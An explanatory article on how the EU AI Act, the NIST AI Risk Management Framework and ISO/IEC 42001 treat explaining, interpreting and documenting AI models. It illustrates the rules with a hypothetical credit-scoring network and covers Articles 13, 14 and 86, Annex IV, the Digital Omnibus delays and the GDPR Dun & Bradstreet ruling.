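# What counts as understanding an AI model under the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

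## What are the three frameworks, and what can "understanding a model" mean?

The EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 set out how organisations should develop and use artificial intelligence. The AI Act is a European Union law. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under all three, organisations are expected in some form to explain their AI systems, interpret the systems' outputs or document how the systems work.

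That expectation is hard to meet because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, produces its outputs. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until the outputs fit the training data, so developers do not write the rules the network follows. Each output depends on a great many weights, most of which also contribute to many unrelated outputs, so an engineer learns almost nothing by reading the weights one at a time.

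The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives one reason for the law: it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether a job applicant or a person claiming a public benefit was treated unfairly. The Act requires the companies behind riskier systems to test them, describe them and give other people enough information to use and supervise them, but it does not ban systems for being opaque. How much understanding meeting these requirements takes depends on what "understanding" means, and none of the three texts defines it.

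### The AI Act: binding law, with most high-risk duties still to come

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. It mainly binds providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. The Act also covers companies outside the EU when they sell into the EU.

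The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots.

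A provider that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. Authorities can also have a system withdrawn from the market. National authorities do most of the enforcing, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises certain systems itself, chiefly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to comply.

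Those high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026. But the Regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June, the decision of the Council (the member states' governments) on 29 June and the final act on 8 July. The Official Journal published the Regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

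The amended timetable runs as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on the bodies that assess high-risk systems; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
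| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

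Many existing systems will remain exempt from the duties even after these dates. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly. The cut-off applies to each type and model of system, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit in time may keep selling others of the same design. Neither the article nor its explanatory recital mentions retraining on new data, which a lender may do every year, so it is unclear whether a retrained network counts as a changed design.

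### The NIST framework: voluntary, with some legal effects at second hand

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a risk management framework for AI. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 for "voluntary use", according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the framework suits organisations of any size and in any sector. It groups their work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable".

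Version 1.0 is still current, though NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not affect the passages on explanation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original title.

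State legislatures can give a voluntary text legal weight by referring to it. Colorado's first AI law required "reasonable care" of companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could demonstrate this care by running a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework. That route ended when the governor signed a repeal on 14 May 2026, and a narrower replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

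Texas still has a provision of this sort. Its AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, and according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), its safe harbours include substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework. Compliance with another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI also qualifies. A company facing action by the Texas attorney general may therefore avoid liability if it has followed NIST's advice.

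### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records through which an organisation manages its AI. ISO describes it as the first standard of its kind and suitable for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, including public agencies. It shares its structure with older management standards such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 27001 on information security, so a company already certified to those standards can add it to its existing processes.

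Organisations adopt ISO/IEC 42001 by choice. One that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors check its management system against the standard's requirements. If it fails, it is refused a certificate or loses the one it has, but no regulator fines it. The pressure to comply comes from customers, because a supplier that loses a certificate its contract requires may also lose the customer. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* reports that the standard has gone from a voluntary text to something large buyers demand of their suppliers. Bright Defense gives no figures for this, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells compliance services.

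The certificate covers the organisation and its procedures, and how much it implies about any particular model is a separate question.

### Four senses of understanding

"Understanding a model" can mean at least four very different things. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applicants from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone who scores under 60. The network reads forty facts about each person, including income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments and postcode. A real system of this kind would be high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose deadline has moved.

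*Operational understanding* is knowing how to use the system and where it fails. The loan officer has it if she knows that the score estimates the chance of repayment within two years, that the developer tested the system mostly on salaried employees, that it makes more mistakes about the self-employed, and that she should check scores within a few points of 60 again. She can learn all this from a good manual without knowing how the network turns forty facts into one number.

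*Case understanding* is knowing why the system gave one particular output. Suppose an applicant is refused with a score of 54 and wants to know why. The bank could name the facts that lowered her score most compared with a typical applicant, such as her two missed payments. It could also name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as having €3,000 less debt. Both answers can be true of the same refusal, but she would act on them differently. The bank can't learn much from either about the next applicant, for whom two missed payments may count for less.

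*Predictive understanding* is the ability to predict how a system will behave, including in new conditions. The bank's risk manager has it if he can say how many more people the network will refuse when a recession cuts incomes, or whether two applicants who differ only in postcode will ever get different scores. Anyone who has the network can find one applicant's score by running it. The risk manager needs a reliable statement about a whole class of applicants, which is harder to get because the network won't have scored most of them. Years of good records might give him that without telling him why any one applicant was refused.

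*Mechanistic understanding* is knowing what the parts of the network do and how they combine to produce the score. An engineer would have part of this understanding if she could show that one group of internal units combines income and debt into a rough measure of the money left over each month, that another group roughly estimates ethnic origin from postcode and occupation, and that the score draws on both. Her understanding could be partial, because she might know those two groups well and the rest of the network not at all.

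With an old-fashioned scorecard, most of these differences disappear. Suppose the bank used this formula instead, with the same pass mark of 60:

score = 60 + 2 × (years in job) − 8 × (missed payments)

An applicant with five years in the job and two missed payments scores 60 + 10 − 16 = 54, and the bank refuses her. With one missed payment she would have scored 62 and got the loan. The formula is the whole computation, contains the reason for each refusal, and predicts every future score, because a missed payment lowers everyone's score by eight points. But the loan officer also needs to know how well the score tracks repayment among the self-employed. The formula doesn't show that, so somebody has to check the score against real borrowers.

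In a neural network, the effect of one fact depends on the others. In a common design, each internal unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the total on only if it is above zero. A missed payment can therefore switch a unit on for one applicant and leave it off for another, lowering the first person's score by fifteen points and the second's by two. Case understanding no longer guarantees predictive understanding, and a person can have either without knowing anything about the units.

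The frameworks divide understanding in different ways. The AI Act has separate provisions for deployers (Article 13), people who oversee a system (Article 14) and people affected by its decisions (Article 86). The recitals of the Omnibus list "unpredictable model behaviour" and "a lack of transparency" as distinct risks, which at least separates prediction from other kinds of understanding. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, links transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it made a decision and interpretability to "why". The chapter covers whether the system will keep performing as intended under a different heading, validity and reliability, where NIST points to testing and monitoring.

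### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

A claim to understand a model in any of these senses needs evidence, which can be behavioural or mechanistic. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's inputs and outputs. It includes test scores, monitoring after release, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The bank gathers it when it runs ten thousand old applications through the network and compares the scores with who repaid, or when it changes only the postcode on each application and checks whether the score changes. The bank only needs to be able to submit applications and read the results. Mechanistic evidence concerns the computation that produces the behaviour, and comes from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to a score. To gather it, an engineer might record the activations for the same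 ten thousand applications and look for a pattern that rises and falls with the ethnic make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. If suppressing that pattern and running the network again changes the scores, she has some evidence that the network was using it. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal activations.

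## What must users, overseers and affected people be able to understand under the AI Act?

Article 13 of the AI Act requires that the companies and authorities using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system also know what it can and cannot do. Article 86 lets a person harmed by a decision made using the system demand an explanation of that decision. None of these articles mentions a model's weights or internal computation, and scholars disagree about whether Article 13 requires an explainable model.

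### Article 13: the deployer

A provider must make a high-risk system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret" its output and use it properly. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the text as it has stood since 27 July 2026. The provider must ensure an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so that both provider and deployer can carry out their other duties under the Act. A system that ranks job applicants may therefore need a different kind of transparency from one that matches faces.

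Deployers get much of the required information from the instructions for use, which must be complete, correct and comprehensible to their readers. In the bank example, the company that built the network writes the instructions and the loan officer works from them. Article 13 lists the minimum contents. Every provider must include some of the main items, while others are required only in certain cases.

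| What the instructions must contain | Qualifier |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | None |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could change them | None |
| Foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | None |
| The system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output | "Where applicable" |
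| Information that enables deployers to interpret the output | "Where applicable" |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "When appropriate" |
| Specifications for input data, or other information on the data used for training and testing | "When appropriate" |

The unqualified items mostly serve operational understanding, and a provider can write most of them from test results. The items on explaining and interpreting outputs are qualified, and Article 13 doesn't specify when they apply. "Where applicable" could mean "if the system has such a feature", in which case a provider that builds no explanation tool has nothing to describe. It could also mean "if deployers need this for the intended use", in which case the maker of a credit-scoring system could hardly leave the information out. The other qualifier also affects the loan officer, who may learn that the network makes more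 mistakes about the self-employed only if the provider thinks it appropriate to tell her.

### Article 14: the person who oversees the system

Article 14 concerns the individuals to whom a deployer assigns human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that these people can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do five things:

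- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- correctly interpret the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available";
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

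Knowing a system's capacities and limitations is again operational understanding. Monitoring also requires a little predictive understanding, because nobody can notice unexpected performance without some idea of what to expect. If the network starts refusing twice as many nurses as it did last year, the bank's overseer needs to know whether that is unexpected.

Interpreting a particular output correctly may call for case understanding. An overseer should take account of available interpretation tools, such as software that estimates how much each fact contributed to a score, but the clause does not oblige the provider to build one. Article 14 also lets providers choose between building measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, and identifying measures for the deployer to carry out. The network's developer could therefore try to meet part of the duty with a procedure, such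 as a rule that a second officer reviews every score between 55 and 65.

The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The second person checks the first person's judgment, even if neither knows why the system matched the two faces.

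The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. When an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. A financial institution that complies with the governance rules of financial services law counts as having met the basic monitoring duty.

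Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but doesn't list what they must know about the model. It also requires that they have authority, which no explanation tool can supply. A loan officer may see exactly why the network refused an applicant, but she can't help if her manager forbids her to override the score.

### Article 86: the person affected

The refused applicant's right is against the bank, as deployer, and not against the company that built the network. As the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives it, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and "the main elements of the decision taken". Several conditions apply:

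- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is high-risk and its use appears in Annex III. Critical infrastructure, such as traffic control or electricity supply, is excluded, and so are systems that are high-risk only as part of an Annex I product.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

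EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make exceptions to this right. The right does not apply where EU law already provides it elsewhere.

*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual written by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for Austria's social affairs ministry, takes the view that people can demand an explanation only if the system's output was relevant to the decision and not merely subordinate. The right can apply even if a human made the final decision. If a credit agency calculates a score and sells it to a phone company, the manual says the customer can probably demand the explanation from the agency, because the score can itself be a preliminary decision. Someone whose loan is approved gets no explanation, since the manual assumes that only negative legal effects count. It warns that courts may read Article 86 differently.

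Article 86 is vague about what the explanation must contain. The applicant is entitled to the main elements "of the decision", which need not be the main elements of the network's computation. Suppose the bank replies that its system estimates the chance of repayment, that she scored 54 and that the bank refuses anyone below 60. That describes the system's role and arguably the decision, but it doesn't tell her what she could dispute or change. If she also learns that two missed payments and her level of debt lowered the score most, she has some case understanding. The word "meaningful" favours the fuller answer, but Article 86 does not explicitly require it.

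Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter IX, and the Digital Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the right depends on the rules that make a system high-risk, which are among the postponed sections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the right follows the high-risk timetable, which starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

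Article 111's exemption for older systems may still defeat many claims, because it covers their "operators", a term that includes deployers. If the bank bought its network in 2026 and never redesigned it, a literal reading would leave an applicant in 2029 without an Article 86 right.

### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal already contained the central phrase of Article 13, with "users" where the law now has "deployers", but it set a higher standard for overseers. It required them to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a system (quoted in Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, 2023), while the final text requires them to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The proposal also required overseers to interpret outputs in light of "the characteristics of the system" and the available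 tools (quoted in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, 2023). The negotiators cut the system's characteristics and kept the tools only as an example.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a more demanding Article 13. Users would have had to know generally how the system works and what data it processes, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected. The final text restored the Commission's wording on interpreting output.

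A deployer can therefore comply without knowing how the system works, provided that it can interpret the output. The negotiators dropped stronger wording, which suggests that they meant to require less, but the evidence is modest because a compromise text does not record why a phrase was removed. Parliament's version would not have required mechanistic understanding either. Someone can give a general account of how a credit model works, such as "it compares applicants with past borrowers", without knowing what the network's units do.

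Over three years, the legislators reduced what professionals must know about an AI system in general but added provisions on explaining individual outputs. *Meaningful XAI* distinguishes global explanations, which describe a system as a whole, from local explanations, which concern one output. It found that the 2021 draft required global explanations, through documentation and instructions, but did not explicitly mention local ones and did not mention a person's ability to contest a decision. The law now refers to information "relevant to explain its output". It also contains Article 86, which gives affected people a claim to know about their own case and which the legislators added late in the drafting, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes.

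### Does Article 13 demand an explainable model?

Article 13 uses the word "interpret" without specifying which of two meanings it intends. A loan officer can interpret an applicant's score of 54 by knowing what such scores mean, which a good manual can teach her. She can also interpret it by knowing why this applicant got 54, which requires a model simple enough to read or a tool that explains individual outputs.

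Gyevnar and colleagues argue that Article 13 requires explainability, because users must be able to interpret the output as well as use the system correctly. They cite the duty to describe the system's characteristics as support, and they read the "interpretation tools and methods" in Article 14 as a reference to explainable AI. They worked from the 2021 proposal, but most of the phrases they rely on remain in the final Act. The structure of Article 13 also supports their reading. Its first paragraph covers how the provider designs the system and its second covers the instructions, so the design duty would add very little if a thorough manual were always enough.

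Others think adequate information is enough. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) argues that the Act calls for transparency, makes no explicit reference to explainability and sets no tangible threshold for providers or regulators to apply. However, the paper quotes Article 13 from the 2021 proposal, and the final text does refer explicitly to explainability. The paper predicts that other laws, including the EU's data protection law, will make explainability a requirement in practice anyway.

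*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) cites a recital in the proposal under which users should be able to interpret output with the help of "relevant documentation and instructions of use". That sounds like a duty to inform, but the paper also finds that Article 13 leaves the technical meaning of interpretability open. According to the paper, a strict reading that required providers to trace an output back through the input data would rule out black-box models for high-risk purposes.

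*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) takes an intermediate position, based on the words about achieving compliance. Under its "compliance-oriented" explainability, a system must be explainable enough for the provider, and later the authorities, to judge whether it meets the Act's other requirements. The degree of explainability needed will differ from one system to the next.

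The final text fits the information reading better. The instructions must describe a system's capability to help explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful high-risk systems have no such capability. The qualifier could instead be meant for systems whose outputs need no explaining, but nothing in the article confirms this. The stricter reading would also ban opaque models in hiring, credit and policing, and it seems unlikely that legislators would impose so broad a ban through the word "interpret" alone.

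Even so, a provider cannot satisfy Article 13 with a manual alone if deployers still cannot make sense of the output. Article 14 also makes the duty stricter where a person has to judge individual outputs. An overseer deciding whether to override a score of 54 needs a reason to think that score is wrong. She could find one in the applicant's file, such as a debt the applicant has already repaid, but a list of the facts that lowered the score would help her see where to look.

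Official guidance could narrow the disagreement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover the separate duties in Article 50, which mostly require companies to disclose that AI is in use. But *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines that the Commission planned for 2026, including some on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers.

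### What eight practitioners told researchers in Munich

People who work with the Act report the same uncertainty. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) of the Technical University of Munich interviewed eight experts in Europe about what explainability means under the Act and what makes it hard to achieve. The researchers approached 50 people through personal contacts, online searches and recommendations, and interviewed the eight who agreed by video between December 2024 and March 2025. The participants had between 5 and 20 years' experience and included a legal expert, a data engineer, two consultants, the head of an AI training company and two scientists who study explainable AI.

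The participants said that explainability has no agreed definition and that the right explanation depends on who receives it. One said that the Act "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Another said that common tools such as SHAP, which explains individual outputs, are too technical for most users. Several complained that companies lack staff who can apply such tools. Some feared that vague rules would lead companies to adopt superficial explanations just to meet a formal requirement. They wanted clearer standards, rules for particular sectors, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a compliance strategy under supervision.

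Two participants also gave their professional opinion that more interpretable models are usually less accurate. The study did not measure this.

Interviews with eight people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. More than four in five of those approached did not take part, and those who did may care more about explainability than most. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, call the study work in progress and propose a large follow-up survey. They also report that the later interviews raised no new themes.

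A background note in the interview guide says that explainability "is considered essential" to meeting the Act's requirements, and that Article 13 obliges providers to make outputs explainable to relevant stakeholders. The article's wording is narrower, and whether it imposes that duty is disputed. The interviews are useful evidence that practitioners find the rules vague, but they can't help decide what Article 13 means.

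### What the GDPR adds, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The applicant may also have an older right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. Scholars argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Goodman and Flaxman said in 2017 that it did, and Wachter and colleagues disagreed. The GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, which is not binding by itself.

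The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February. An Austrian mobile operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to her refusal.

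In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because it thought the company had already told CK enough. She sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert added that the company should list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" requires.

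The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. The person must be able to understand the reasons for the decision so that they can contest it. Under the test in the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

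The Court ruled that a company cannot simply hand over a formula or a description of every computational step, because most people could not follow it. The company also cannot refuse to explain a decision because the system is too complex. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. The bank's statement that its applicant would have passed with €3,000 less debt is an explanation of this kind.

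The company must also show the authority or court any information that it considers a trade secret or that contains other people's data. The authority or court then decides how much of it the person may see. The judges ruled out Austria's blanket exception for trade secrets.

The word "actually" means that an explanation has to be true of the system as well as easy to follow, which affects the choice of technique. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a simple explanation, equal weighting, that did not match the result, and the Court required it to explain how it had reached that result. An accurate explanation is hard to guarantee for a neural network, because a tool that explains single outputs can produce plausible reasons that differ from what the network computed.

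The ruling interprets the GDPR and does not bind anyone directly on Article 86, which differs from it in several ways.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Significant decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The controller, who determines how and why to use the personal data | The deployer |
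| What the person learns | The logic involved, and the significance and likely consequences of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The consumer organisation BEUC still wants the ruling to determine how Article 86 is interpreted. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that both laws concern a right to explanation and use the word "meaningful", and that the Court derived the content of the right from its purpose. BEUC concludes that an explanation under the AI Act should let people detect breaches of that Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and complain to the authorities.

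The argument from purpose is partly persuasive. A court that rejected a bare formula under the GDPR would probably also reject one under Article 86, which requires explanations to be "clear" as well as meaningful. But BEUC's conclusion goes well beyond the text, because the main elements of one decision would not normally include how the provider validated its model, and the bank may not know that. A deployer can pass on only the information it has, which is why *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers the provider's duties under Article 13 together with the affected person's right under Article 86.

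The two rights also overlap less than they seem to, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. The research programme AlgoSoc asked what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. That depends on how far the GDPR reaches, which the Court extended in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. If the bank automatically refuses everyone below 60, the applicant who scored 54 should therefore use the GDPR. Article 86 is more likely to help an applicant who scored 61 and was turned down by a loan officer who weighed the score against the rest of the file.

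## What must the provider of a high-risk system document, and what do European standards add?

Much of what the bank knows, and so can tell a refused applicant, comes from the provider, the company that built the network. The provider must give the authorities far more detail. Article 11 of the AI Act requires it to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale. Under the wording the European Union adopted in July 2026, this documentation must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this, "in a clear and comprehensive form". A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state to assess high-risk systems.

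Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. A provider can supply nearly all of them from its design records and test results, without knowing what the network's internal units do. The phrases "general logic" (of the system and its algorithms) and "relevance of the different parameters" might require more. European standards could make such phrases precise enough to check, but the only standard with legal effect so far covers how a company organises its work.

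### Annex IV item by item

The table below follows the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. Design facts are what the developers decided or did, test results are what they measured, and internals are the computation inside the trained model.

| Item | What the file must contain | What this asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended purpose, version, hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Design facts |
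| 2(a) | Development steps, including any use of other companies' pre-trained systems | Design facts |
| 2(b) | General logic of the system and of the algorithms | Design facts, possibly internals |
| 2(b) | Key design choices, assumptions, main classification choices, trade-offs | Design facts |
| 2(b) | What the system should optimise for | Design facts |
| 2(b) | "Relevance of the different parameters" | Unclear, possibly internals |
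| 2(b) | Expected output and its quality | Design facts and test results |
| 2(c) | Software architecture and computing resources | Design facts |
| 2(d) | Training data: origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Design facts |
| 2(e) | Assessment of the oversight measures needed, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | Design facts |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Design facts |
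| 2(g) | Validation and testing, with signed reports | Test results |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Design facts |
| 3 | Capabilities, limitations, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Mostly test results |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Design facts |
| 5, 6 and 9 | Risk management, changes over the system's life, monitoring after sale | Records of procedures |
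| 7 and 8 | Standards applied, declaration of conformity | Legal records |

Design facts can be important. The developer of the credit network might write that it trained the network to predict whether a borrower repays within two years. If it had trained the network to predict the bank's profit instead, people who pay late and run up fees might have scored well. But such a statement describes only what the developer aimed at, so even a truthful one won't reveal whether the network estimates ethnic origin from postcode and occupation because that improves its predictions.

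Item 2(g) requires the provider to describe its test data and its metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts". The responsible people must date and sign the test reports, so an authority knows whom to question and which version of the system they tested. Under item 4, the provider must also justify its choice of metrics. For example, if 95% of borrowers repay, a network that approves everybody is right 95% of the time, so reporting only that figure would not show whether the network can identify borrowers who won't repay.

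The topics listed in item 3 are mostly about performance and risk, although it also asks for detailed information on the system's "functioning", which could suggest its internal workings. One topic is accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. Item 3 asks for this without qualification, while the instructions for deployers need to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". An authority may therefore learn that the network makes more mistakes about the self-employed even if the loan officer is not told.

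Item 2(e) also narrows a gap in Article 13, which requires the instructions to cover information for interpreting outputs only "where applicable". The provider must include in the technical documentation an assessment of which technical measures deployers need to interpret outputs. A provider that builds no explanation tool should at least have to record why a loan officer can interpret the outputs without one.

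### What is a "parameter", and can anyone state its relevance?

In machine learning, a parameter is usually one of the numbers that training adjusts. The AI Act does not define "parameter", but it uses the word in this sense at least once. Its definition of training data, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* prints alongside the annex, refers to fitting a system's "learnable parameters".

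CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a preview of a draft standard on quality management, contains an example simple enough to satisfy the most literal reading. A developer trains the formula y = θ₀ + θ₁x on data and gets y = 3 + 7x, so the parameters are 3 and 7. The output is 3 when x is 0 and rises by 7 for each unit of x, so the relevance of both parameters is easy to state. The bank's old scorecard would also pass, since its parameters include the eight points it deducts for each missed payment.

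Suppose the credit network feeds its forty facts into a layer of 100 units, then into another 100, and then into a single score. It has 40 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 14,100 weights. Each of the 201 units also has a constant, which makes 14,301 parameters. The developer could print them all but could not usefully explain the relevance of most of them individually. A large language model has billions of parameters. If Annex IV required an account of every weight, no provider of a large neural network could comply, so reading it that way is as implausible as reading Article 13 as a ban on opaque models.

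"Parameters" might instead mean inputs, such as debt, income and postcode. The developer can get behavioural evidence of an input's relevance by shuffling its values among applicants and measuring how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling missed payments cuts the network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, and shuffling postcodes cuts it only to 89%, missed payments matter more to its accuracy.

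The word could also mean settings that the developers choose, such as the number of layers, or how heavily training penalises approving a bad borrower compared with refusing a good one. This meaning best fits the phrase's position in Annex IV, in a list of "design specifications" directly after what the system should optimise for, because developers specify settings, whereas training produces weights.

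The annex on general-purpose models, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the "number of parameters", which must mean weights, and a few lines later the relevance of the different parameters. Lawyers normally expect a word to keep its meaning within one text, so the second item would also refer to weights. But that item ends with "as applicable", so the drafters seem to have accepted that some developers would have nothing to report. Annex IV has a similar qualifier in its opening words, which applies to its whole list.

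A careful provider would document both the system's settings and the influence of each input. This would satisfy every reading of the requirement except the one about individual weights.

"General logic" is easier to document. The draft quality standard defines a machine learning algorithm as the procedure that determines a model's parameters from data, and the model as the result. If "algorithms" has that meaning in Annex IV, the developer knows their logic because it chose the training procedure. The logic of the whole system is harder to describe, but the word "general" suggests that a summary is enough, for example that the network uses patterns linking past borrowers' circumstances to repayment.

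### What the Digital Omnibus simplified for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may provide the elements of Annex IV "in a simplified manner". The Digital Omnibus gives the same option to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME category. The Commission must create a form for this. Firms that choose the simplified option must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

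The required elements stay the same, so a start-up must still address its system's general logic and parameters. Since most EU companies are SMEs, the Commission's wording of those questions on the form may matter more in practice than the wording of the annex.

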